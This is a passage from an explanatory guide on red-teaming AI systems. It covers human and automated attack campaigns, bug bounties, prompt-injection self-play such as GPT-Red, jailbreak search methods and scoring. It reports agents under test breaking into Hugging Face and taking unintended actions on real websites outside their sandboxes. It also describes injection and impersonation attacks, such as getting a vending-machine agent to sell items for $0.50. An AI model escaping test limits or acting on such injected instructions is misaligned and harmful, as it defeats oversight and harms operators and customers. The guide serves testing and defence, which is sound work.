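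Testers should also confirm that every task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task may look for a way around it. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. The restaurant chain could cause a milder version of this problem by asking its assistant to issue a refund while the refund tool was broken.

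Agents under test, like deployed agents, need live monitoring that also covers their network traffic. Anthropic advises giving the monitor the scope of the exercise so that it can end any run that goes outside that scope and alert a person. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made that judgement after it knew what the monitor needed to detect.

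Besides changing its monitoring, OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and it is building tools to halt all evaluations of a given type at once. It is also extending its alignment tests to models used only internally. The model that drove the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so tests limited to release candidates would have missed it. In August the company disclosed a two-week pause in training, but told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

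Anthropic paused its hacking tests, moved the riskiest internal ones to stronger sandboxes and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run. In October it reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. It described the effects as minimal, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The company moved some tests offline and restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. Its new blocking tools stopped every case in the report, though it already knew about these cases.

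Offline tests are safer but less realistic. The restaurant chain can recover some realism by building a copy of its ordering system, filling it with invented customers and connecting it to a payment service that moves no money.

### A one-page plan

OpenAI plans to review how it agrees with outside testers on internet access, lowered safeguards, credentials, stop conditions and escalation. A small company needs to settle the same points. Another team could adapt the restaurant chain's plan by keeping the left column and rewriting the right.

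| Decision | The restaurant chain's entry |
|---|---|
| Harms, worst first | Wrong allergy advice; disclosure of customer data; refunds that policy forbids; disclosure of the sauce recipe |
| Attackers | An honest customer with an allergy; a fraudster with an ordinary account, no technical training and $500 to spend; a stranger who can only send email |
| Target | The full product, with the prompt, filters and refund tool all on; one repeat with the chain's own filters off |
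| Version | The release candidate, with its model version, prompt and settings on file; no changes after 1 March without notice to the testers |
| Success | A written rule for each harm, with three examples that count and three that don't |
| Search | Four testers for two weeks, with at least one day on each harm and two days for harms not on the list |
| Measurement | 300 refund goals in the proportions of past fraud, one conversation of up to 20 messages for each; a separate set of allergy questions with answers from the kitchen |
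| Environment | A copy of the ordering system with invented customers, no real payments, no internet access and no live passwords; a check before every run |
| Monitoring | An automatic monitor that knows the scope; a named person on call who can end every run |
| Emergency stop | Any contact with a real customer, payment or outside system |
| Normal end | All measurement attempts complete and the search time used up |
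| People | Testers from outside the product team; developers make the fixes; the operations director decides on launch |
| Changes to the plan | Date, reason and results under both the old and new rules |
| Next test | After any change to the model, prompt or tools, and within six months in any case |

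## Testing with people

The restaurant chain's plan gives four testers two weeks to search for failures. Someone still has to find the testers, instruct them, build them an interface, pay them, check their findings and make sure the work doesn't harm them. Ganguli and colleagues described each of these steps for a 2022 campaign at Anthropic that collected 38,961 attacks.

### Recruiting, pay and the task

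Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Of these, 307 came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelance site Upwork. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they made at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour.

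Paying workers by the set rewards speed. Some workers wrote one template, which asked for an insult starting with a certain letter for a certain group, and resubmitted it with new letters and groups. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The number of people recruited is therefore a poor guide to the variety of attacks in a collection.

Workers were told to make the assistant "behave badly" and given a few suggested topics, but were otherwise free to decide what to try. Before each conversation, the worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. At every turn the model gave two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Showing two replies gave workers twice as many chances to catch a failure. Their choices also provided training data, because each one labelled one reply as worse than the other. Workers did not know which model they were attacking.

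Anthropic asked testers for about four turns per conversation, and most conversations had between one and four. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind campaign in which testers averaged 16 turns. Short conversations take less time, but they miss failures that build up gradually. The practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed also found risks that emerge only over several turns.

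### Reviewing the findings

At the end of each conversation, Anthropic's workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. They reported succeeding about 35% of the time. To check these ratings, Anthropic had three reviewers score each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale.

Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. People reading the same transcript often disagreed about whether the model had done anything wrong. Anthropic had chosen not to define "harmful", which probably made the disagreement worse.

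DeepMind designed its STAR method to learn from such disagreements. Two annotators rate each dialogue on a four-point scale and write down their reasons. If their ratings are two or more points apart, a third person reads the dialogue and both explanations, then gives a separate verdict. The written reasons showed that some disputes were about the rules, such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype broke a rule, or whether the model was at fault if the tester had tricked it. An organiser can settle both questions by writing clearer rules.

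Other disagreements depend on who is rating the dialogue. DeepMind had medical professionals rate medical dialogues, and mostly had members of a demographic group rate dialogues that attacked that group. Group members judged that the model had broken a rule in 45% of the dialogues about their group. The rate for outsiders is 30% in the paper's text and 39% in its table. The table's figure is more plausible, because outsiders' rates for hate speech and for stereotypes were each 41%. Group members flagged 50% for hate speech and 44% for stereotypes, and only the difference for hate speech was statistically clear.

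DeepMind also had group members carry out half the attacks on their own group, and found that these members were not significantly more successful than outsiders. A team that can recruit only a few members of a group should therefore probably use them as reviewers rather than attackers.

### Care for testers and reviewers

Reviewers have to read whatever testers choose to write. Anthropic warned both groups about the material. It told testers to stay within their own tolerance for risk and suggested breaks. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. Anthropic paid reviewers by the hour because content moderation specialists had advised that quotas add to the stress. It also gave them a chat channel shared with the research staff.

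In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This low average is somewhat reassuring, but the survey was optional, and people who disliked the work may have left before answering it.

People still have to read disturbing material when the attacks are automated. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI models to write the attacks, but had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked the results.

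### What Anthropic found in 2022

The campaign compared models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, or weights. At each size, crowdworkers attacked four versions.

| Version | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The model saw one sample conversation and had no safety measure | Baseline; no clear change with size |
| Prompted | The model saw 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | About as easy to attack as the plain version |
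| Best of 16 | A scoring model picked the two least harmful of 16 replies | Hardest to attack overall, often because its replies were evasive |
| Trained on feedback | Reinforcement learning rewarded replies that the scoring model rated well | Harder to attack with size according to the scoring model, but not according to the attackers |

The paper's main result was that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The trend appears in ratings from the scoring model, and Anthropic had trained these chatbots to earn high ratings from that same model. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

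The crowd also missed important kinds of attack. Some of the models were trained on computer code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to make them write harmful code. Anthropic's staff got harmful replies by asking the model to play a malevolent character, an attack type missing from the crowd's collection. Among the common types, attempts to get help with lying or cheating succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler than requests for hate speech.

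Later work has superseded much of this. The four versions had at most one main safeguard each, fewer than a commercial chatbot usually has in 2026. The result on model size may not hold for newer models, as Microsoft's experience with its Phi-3 series suggests. A four-turn chat reveals little about an agent that reads email and spends money. Most published work now uses automated attackers, and the review by Feffer and colleagues covers 190 automated methods and only 38 exercises with human testers. The findings about people have lasted better, because organisers still have to deal with uneven effort, bad incentives and disagreement about harm.

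### How instructions steer the results

In that review, Feffer and colleagues found that instructions varied in 13 ways. Some left testers free to look for any bad behaviour, while others named one area of risk and defined every category within it. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks.

The researchers then tested whether the wording of the instructions matters. They took instructions from five real campaigns with human testers, including Anthropic's from 2022, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific asked for help making a particular poison. An AI model followed each set to write 100 attacks, then refined them. The researchers sent every attack to five target models,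 and 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts gave usable results. Another AI model scored the responses from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Examples of attacks | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definition of the harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
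| Description of the harm | 18.3% broad, 16.1% narrower, 17.3% most specific |

The last feature, how specific the instructions were, worked in opposite directions for psychological and physical harm, which the averages don't show. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best, with a 22.7% success rate. For physical harm, success fell from 14.6% with the broadest instructions to 12.5% with the most specific. The drop was steepest on GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded targets, from 13.9% to 5.3%. The researchers think naming a severe harm triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids.

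Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by a factor of 1.31. If a campaign finds few failures, therefore, the model may be safe or the instructions may have been unhelpful. Feffer and colleagues argue that developers should publish or at least describe the instructions, because nobody can interpret a success rate without them.

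The case for disclosure is strong, but the evidence on particular features is weaker. The researchers assigned only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so other differences between those texts may explain part of the apparent effect of examples and definitions. Together, the four features in the table accounted for only about 6% of the variation in results.

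The experiment also had no human testers. A person who sees an example might copy it fifty times, which could raise the success rate and reduce the variety of failures found. The restaurant chain could guard against this by giving examples to only two of its four testers.

### Covering harms and groups systematically

To stop testers from returning to the same easy attacks, STAR assembles each tester's instructions from up to five parts:

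1. the rule the model should break;
2. how hard to push, at a low, medium or high level;
3. the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment;
4. a topic, which the tester chooses before starting;
5. for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target.

The organiser might ask one of the restaurant chain's testers to pose as a customer whose dinner arrived late and push gently for a refund that the rules forbid. Another tester would try to break the same rule while posing as a different customer and pushing harder. The organiser can then count the attacks on each combination of rule, customer and pressure, and assign more attacks where there are too few.

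The number of combinations grows quickly. DeepMind's list had 15 demographic groups: four racial groups, three gender groups and eight pairings of race and gender. Two rules and three levels of pressure turn these into 90 combinations, before counting uses or topics. DeepMind stopped at these five parts (group, rule, level of pressure, use and topic) because people can keep only so much in mind while attacking. It collected 8,360 dialogues from 227 testers in January 2024.

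DeepMind found no significant difference between racial groups or between gender groups taken separately. When it looked at race and gender together, it found that the model was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some groups of non-White women. This analysis was exploratory, so the finding is better treated as a lead to test again than as a settled result. DeepMind also recruited fewer non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men than it wanted, so its coverage of those groups was thinner.

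Weidinger and colleagues compared their STAR dialogues with Anthropic's from 2022 and with those from a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The STAR dialogues clustered around gender, race and medicine, as the instructions intended. Anthropic's dialogues, collected with looser instructions, also clustered, around malicious acts, explicit fiction and crime. The looser instructions did not produce broader coverage, though the researchers judged breadth mainly by looking at a map of the dialogues.

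None of the three collections closely matched conversations that real users had flagged as bad, many of which were about ordinary advice or computer code. STAR can spread testers evenly over a list of harms, but someone still has to identify the harms missing from it.

### Domain experts and crowdworkers

Crowdworkers are good at finding harms that most adults recognise, such as insults and bullying. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their workers could judge an answer about making a bomb, and suggested bringing in specialist organisations.

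Experts cost more per hour, but tester pay can be a small part of the budget, so a large developer will probably find it harder to find the right experts than to pay them. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on its crowd, or about $1.50 per attack, and estimated that engineering and computing raised the cost of the whole project at least tenfold. That $60,000 would buy 3,000 hours of work at $20 an hour, or 400 hours of a specialist's time at an assumed $150 an hour. Anthropic reported spending 150 hours with biosecurity experts in 2023, well under half of those 400 hours.

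Knowing a subject also doesn't mean knowing how to attack a model, so Anthropic had to teach those experts to get past refusals. Experienced attackers benefit from good access and time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with two government testing bodies, whose testers could see how classifiers scored their attacks and adjust their next attempts. Anthropic and the testers were in touch daily at critical times. Anthropic found that repeated work of this kind uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation could, but it also takes up the developer's staff time.

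The choice of tester should depend on the harm being tested for, because a biologist may overlook a slur that a crowdworker would spot. The restaurant chain should have its kitchen staff test the allergy advice and its fraud investigator test the refunds. A few dozen ordinary customers could test everything else.

### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders only for attacks that work. Software companies have long used bounties to find security flaws. Bounties give the developer ideas from many people, but participants have little reason to report failed attempts, so bounties are better for finding attacks than for estimating how often they succeed.

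Many AI bounties are for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak of safeguards the company had not yet released. Anthropic was mainly interested in jailbreaks that could help someone misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a standing scheme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The scheme is used to find jailbreaks and to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks.

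Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a bounty of more than 1,000 hours that found no universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. Quartz (2026) separately reports that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations also found none.

These figures are good evidence that a casual user is unlikely to stumble on a universal jailbreak, but much weaker evidence that none exists. Suppose testers find such jailbreaks at random, at a steady average rate. If that rate were three per 1,000 hours, 1,000 hours of testing would still find none about 5% of the time (*e* to the power of −3). If it were one per 10,000 hours, a 1,000-hour bounty would find none about 90% of the time. At that same rate, 20,000 people trying for an hour each after release would find two on average.

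The value of an hour of testing depends on who does it and how long they work. Twenty-five specialists working 40 hours each can build on what they learn, while 1,000 newcomers with an hour each may all try the same tricks. A useful report would therefore give the number of testers, their skill and access, the prize, and the exact version they attacked, as well as the total hours.

A model without a universal jailbreak may still be vulnerable to narrower ones. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* reported that 11 jailbreaks from the security company's existing catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. This is the vendor's own count, and it does not show how much harm the jailbreaks would allow.

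Narrow jailbreaks can have large consequences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users on 12 June. Anthropic investigated and found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, and said at the time that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

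Developers and outsiders can also disagree about whether an attack worked. The journalist Eduard Kovacs reported that Anthropic had examined another researcher's examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A bounty therefore needs a written standard of proof before anyone submits a claim. In July Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and proposed a severity scale that gives the lowest rating to jailbreaks that offer attackers nothing beyond their existing tools.

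Anthropic also trained a new classifier before restoring access. It said the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. The original bounty's 1,000 hours of testing were therefore done on an earlier set of safeguards.

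## Testing with automated attackers

People write attacks slowly, and organisers pay for every hour. An attacker model, an AI model that writes and revises attacks on the target, can produce hundreds of thousands. Getting attacks that both work and differ from one another is much harder.

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested a DeepMind chatbot for offensive replies. The chatbot ran on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, which also generated the test questions. A smaller model, trained on dialogues that Xu and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers, estimated the probability that each reply was offensive.

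### Success and variety in the DeepMind study

The researchers generated questions in four ways:

1. Zero-shot generation: they gave Gopher the heading of a list of questions and let it continue the list, with no examples to copy.
2. Few-shot generation: they added five questions from the zero-shot batch as examples, strongly favouring those that had drawn offensive replies.
3. Supervised learning: they trained Gopher further on the zero-shot questions that had worked.
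4. Reinforcement learning: they let this trained version write new questions, rewarded it when the replies were offensive, and adjusted it to earn more reward.

The few-shot method selected questions with probability proportional to *e* to the power of *r*/0.1, where *r* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive. A question with an *r* of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be selected as one with an *r* of 0.1.

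For reinforcement learning, the reward was −log(1 − *r*). This comes to about 0.7 when *r* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *r* is 0.99. Nothing in the formula rewards a new idea, so an attacker that finds one reliable question can earn the most by repeating it. To counter this, the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from what the model would have written before reinforcement learning. A weight, α, set the balance:

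loss = α × drift penalty + (1 − α) × reinforcement-learning loss

The zero-shot method produced 500,000 questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning with α at 0.3 raised that rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Most of them asked, in some form, what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A developer who wants a list of different faults would learn more from the zero-shot method.

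With α at 0.4, the questions were about as successful and as varied as those written by paid human adversaries. But the researchers measured variety by overlap in wording, so two questions could count as different even if they exploited the same fault.

People and the model also asked different kinds of questions. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions and at most 19% of the questions generated with reinforcement learning. The crowdworkers tended to provoke the chatbot openly, while Gopher's mostly polite questions showed that the chatbot could be offensive without provocation. Of the 100 phrases most likely to elicit an offensive reply, 37 never appeared in the human dataset.

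The same set-up can find other harms if the tester changes the check. Perez and colleagues used a program to search for replies that copied 13 consecutive words from Gopher's training data, and found 1,709. They then had Gopher write 100,000 questions asking for phone numbers. The chatbot gave a number in 3,206 replies, and some belonged to real people or hospitals.

These checks are simple because a program can match text exactly. A classifier for offensive language makes mistakes, and an attacker trained on its scores can learn to exploit those mistakes. When a classifier raises many false alarms, Perez and colleagues recommend that people or other classifiers confirm the failures it flags. This confirmation doesn't catch harmful replies that the classifier never flags.

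### Ways of searching for an attack

The 2022 chatbot relied on a prompt for its good behaviour, so ordinary questions produced thousands of failures. Commercial models in 2026 refuse most openly harmful requests, so an attacker usually has to search for a version of the request that works. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that many methods share. An attacker model writes an attack, the target replies, an evaluator scores the reply, and the attacker model uses the score to revise the attack. The methods differ mainly in how they use failed attempts.

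In a fixed-template attack, a program puts each harmful request into a set of stored disguises, such as a role-play, a translation or a cipher, and sends every combination without adapting to the model's replies. With 300 requests and 20 templates, that makes 6,000 attempts. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but developers can train against the templates once they know them. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the research institute AI4I, reports tests of four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts.

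In one-shot persuasion, an attacker model rewrites the request once for each technique on a list, such as an appeal to authority or to sympathy. To get the restaurant chain's sauce recipe, it might write one message posing as a health inspector and another posing as a grieving relative of the chef. The wording is new each time, so a filter can't simply match it against known attacks. But the attacker model still doesn't use refusals to revise its requests.

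In refinement, the attacker model uses the target's reply and the evaluator's score to identify why an attack failed and write another version. It repeats this until an attack succeeds or it reaches a limit on attempts. PAIR is a well-known example. The attacker model can keep producing variations of its first attempt. It can also drift towards an easier request and succeed at that, so the evaluator should compare each reply with the original goal.

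Refinement usually starts a new conversation for each version, but Crescendo, another method in the survey by Purpura and colleagues, stays in one. It begins with harmless questions and makes each new request a small step from the target's previous answer.

Tree search methods, such as TAP, develop several ideas at once. Suppose the attacker model has five promising attacks and writes three variations of each. An evaluator removes the five variations that have strayed furthest from the goal, and the program sends the other ten to the target. It then keeps the five with the highest scores and repeats the process. Each round takes ten queries to the target, but the search doesn't depend on a single idea.

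Evolving a varied archive of attacks is a method designed for coverage. The tester draws a grid with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, so four harms and five styles give 20 cells. The program picks an existing attack, has a model rewrite it to fit a particular cell, and tests the result. If the new attack does better than the one already in that cell, it replaces it. A very successful attack can fill only its own cell, so it can't crowd out the others as the "invisible" questions did. The search is still limited to the harms and styles that the tester thought to include.

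Attackers who have the target's weights can also calculate which changes to the text would make a harmful answer more likely. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found these methods unreliable for language models and generally recommends searching over ordinary text instead. The team tailored several kinds of search to 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

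### Training an attacker

All the text-based methods above can run with an off-the-shelf attacker model. Training the attacker lets it apply what it learns on one task to the next, but getting varied attacks is again a problem. OpenAI observed that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that don't work. As one remedy, it had a capable model brainstorm many specific goals, then trained the attacker to pursue them.

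In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model with only 8 billion parameters. A larger model turned a plain-language goal into specific examples, possible disguises and a marking scheme, and the small model then wrote attacks. It received a low reward for output with no readable attack, slightly more for a readable attack that failed, and a high reward for one that worked. Training also improved its attacks for goals it had not seen. The researchers checked those results with separate detection programs, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to score well with its marker. A company with an unusual concern, such as keeping a sauce recipe secret, could use this approach without first building a classifier for it.

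OpenAI worked on a much larger scale. It first used reinforcement learning to train an attacker for its Atlas browser agent, then in July 2026 announced GPT-Red, a model that mainly writes prompt injections. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

GPT-Red can test a draft of an attack before it commits to one. It writes the draft in a file and sends it to a tool that queries the target, which OpenAI calls the defender during training. The tool runs the defender on its task with the draft inserted at a fixed place. It then returns a record of what the defender did, scores from judge models, and the probabilities the defender assigned to each piece of text. Those probabilities can show that a failed attack came close to succeeding.

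*GPT-Red* reports an experiment comparing two versions of an attacker model with no special training. One made independent attempts, and the other could revise its attack after each query. With the same number of queries, the second version broke the defender on more tasks, and its lead grew as the number of queries rose. The GPT-Red model itself used queries to find a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. Fourteen answers are enough to identify one of 10,000 PINs, even if each is only yes or no.

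### GPT-Red's self-play loop

In self-play, the attacker and its defenders train at the same time, and each makes the task harder for the other. Suppose a defender has the job of the restaurant chain's assistant, summarising customers' complaints from email. One round would go as follows:

1. The training software picks the task, the starting files and a defender from the pool.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as the body of one email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting a $50 refund. It also shows GPT-Red a limited part of the defender's work.
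3. GPT-Red drafts and tests attacks with the tool, then submits one. The software discards the practice runs.
4. The software checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. It inserts the attack into the email, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. It checks whether the refund went out and whether the defender finished the summary, and calculates a reward for each model.
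7. It uses those rewards to update both models.

The attacker's and defender's rewards usually aren't exact opposites. OpenAI rewards the defender both for completing its task and for resisting the attack, so the defender can't succeed by ignoring every email. For jailbreaks, a judge model scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer.

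The validity check stops GPT-Red from succeeding in ways that a real attacker couldn't. A stranger can write an email to the restaurant chain but can't rewrite the assistant's instructions, so GPT-Red may change only the email. The check can also enforce a maximum length or the format that the email tool expects. For jailbreaks, it rejects conversations that no plausible user would have. It also rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, since the answer would give the user little new.

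Some recorded successes were still meaningless. In one example from OpenAI, a rule told the target never to output certain Unicode symbols, and an attacker model asked it to reply in Chinese. The program that checked the rule counted the Chinese text as a violation. People therefore need to read a sample of successes even when a program scores the attacks.

When OpenAI used only one defender in early experiments, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, much as Gopher had settled on invisibility. Adding defenders with different strengths made this less effective, because a trick that fooled one might fail on the next, and the attacker did better by probing each defender for its particular weakness. To test this, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried the attacks found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which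 suggests that the attacker had tailored them. This is only indirect evidence of variety, though, because two versions of the same trick may also work on different models.

### GPT-Red compared with people

OpenAI used scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection challenge to compare GPT-Red with human attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the challenge in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

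Each participant controlled part of one email, file, web page or similar source. The text they hid there had to make an agent take a specific harmful action, and in nearly all scenarios the agent's final reply also had to give no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to cause, which is more than most real attackers would know. They could also try an attack and see the response before submitting the attack for judging.

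OpenAI rebuilt the challenge internally, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to its announcement, *GPT-Red* succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without practising. It did considerably better with the query tool, but not as well as GPT-Red. GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes partly from the tool and partly from its training.

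The gap is large, but the comparison was uneven. Participants chose which scenarios to attack, without knowing which model they faced, and a few skilled people influenced the results disproportionately. The 272,000 attempts average about 500 for each pairing of model and scenario, but some pairings received far more effort than others. OpenAI also describes the measure inconsistently. The announcement gives the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, while the paper also refers to an average attack success rate. The two would differ greatly if people made many attempts at a scenario and only one worked.

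According to the paper, GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. In this challenge, people had already written the scenarios and chosen the harmful actions. GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks spread over several turns.

One test gives some evidence that GPT-Red's skill carries over to live systems. OpenAI had it attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. An outside attacker might not have had such a close simulation to practise on.

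OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red. It used the model's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and held some back for testing.

### The 400-turn test of Fable 5

GPT-Red mostly tests whether a stranger can take over an agent. Anthropic built an automated attacker for a different threat, a user who wants help with hacking. In tests for the June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5, the attacker model was a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to get Fable 5 to complete short hacking tasks with the cybersecurity safeguards switched on.

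The attacker model could run the target for up to 400 turns. If a safeguard blocked it, it could return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again. It could also split a task into smaller, less suspicious pieces. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that failures would normally reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

The attacker succeeded on 5.4% of tasks against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. It succeeded on 73% against Opus 4.7. Fable 5's underlying model was more skilled than the other two, so the low success rate against it is good evidence that its safeguards blocked far more of this attacker's attempts.

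This testing is weaker evidence about real hacking. Anthropic cautions in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyber use, and some required only encrypting files on a remote server. For the same reason, Anthropic doesn't consider the remaining 5.4% a significant weakness. It reported no successful jailbreaks so far on more complex and realistic tasks.

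The attacker model may also have made the safeguards look stronger than they were. Anthropic developed it while improving its classifiers, and trained those classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated attackers. If the test attacks resembled the training attacks, an unfamiliar attacker might do better. A more capable attacker might also do better, since the attacker model, Opus 4.7, was older and weaker than the model it was attacking.

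In the public bug bounty, people attacked Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's, under different restrictions. They couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, and they had no access to the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks. In about 100,000 attempts, they found two jailbreaks, each limited to a single task. That result can't be compared with 5.4% of tasks, because one automated run could include hundreds of turns and many fresh starts.

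The 5.4% figure also applies only to the safeguards of June 2026. Anthropic later set Fable 5.1's safeguards to allow some searches for software vulnerabilities, so running the same test on that version would measure a different policy.

### When to use people, automation or both

In 2025 Nasr and colleagues still considered people the most effective at finding attacks tailored to a defence, though expensive to use at scale. In their comparison, people succeeded in every scenario. GPT-Red's results suggest that people are no longer the most effective at prompt injection when the scenario is fixed and the attacker can practise. The choice between human and automated attackers now depends largely on how well the tester can define the harm and check for it.

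| Situation | Who should attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has listed the likely harms | People | They can notice a harm that no marking scheme covers |
| A program can check the result, as with a refund or a deleted file | Automation | It can make thousands of attempts at little cost per attempt |
| Only an expert can judge the answer | Both: a model writes attacks and experts judge the answers | Experts' time is scarce, and a judge model may miss the harm |
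| The attack needs a long conversation or an image | Both, with people leading | Automated attackers such as GPT-Red have had less training on these |
| A safeguard blocks obvious requests | Both: people find an approach and a model varies it | Small changes may get past the safeguard, and testing them by hand is slow |

When human testers and an attacker model both take part, the humans should usually start. They can find the first working attacks and write down what counts as success, and the model can then use those attacks as starting points. The UK AI Security Institute combined manual and automated methods when it attacked Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

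The restaurant chain's testers could spend a week looking for ways to get a forbidden refund. An attacker model could then work on their best ideas overnight in the copy of the ordering system, while a program checks whether any money went out. In the morning, the fraud investigator would read every apparent success and a sample of the failures. This method is less suitable for the allergy questions, because a model that keeps rewriting a question until the answer is wrong may end up with a question no customer would ask.

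## Scoring attacks and reading the result

After a night of automated attacks, the restaurant chain may have thousands of conversations to score. It has to decide which count as successful attacks, how to calculate a success rate, and what it can conclude if none succeeded.

### One try or many

A judge, which may be a person, a program or an AI model, decides whether each attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the "attack success rates" in published jailbreak work give the share of goals met, not the share of attempts that succeeded. For example, testers might make 20 attempts at each of 300 refund goals and count a goal as met if any attempt works. The rate then depends on how many attempts they allow per goal.

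Suppose each try at a goal has the same chance of success, *p*, and the tries are independent. All *K* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so:

chance of at least one success in *K* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |

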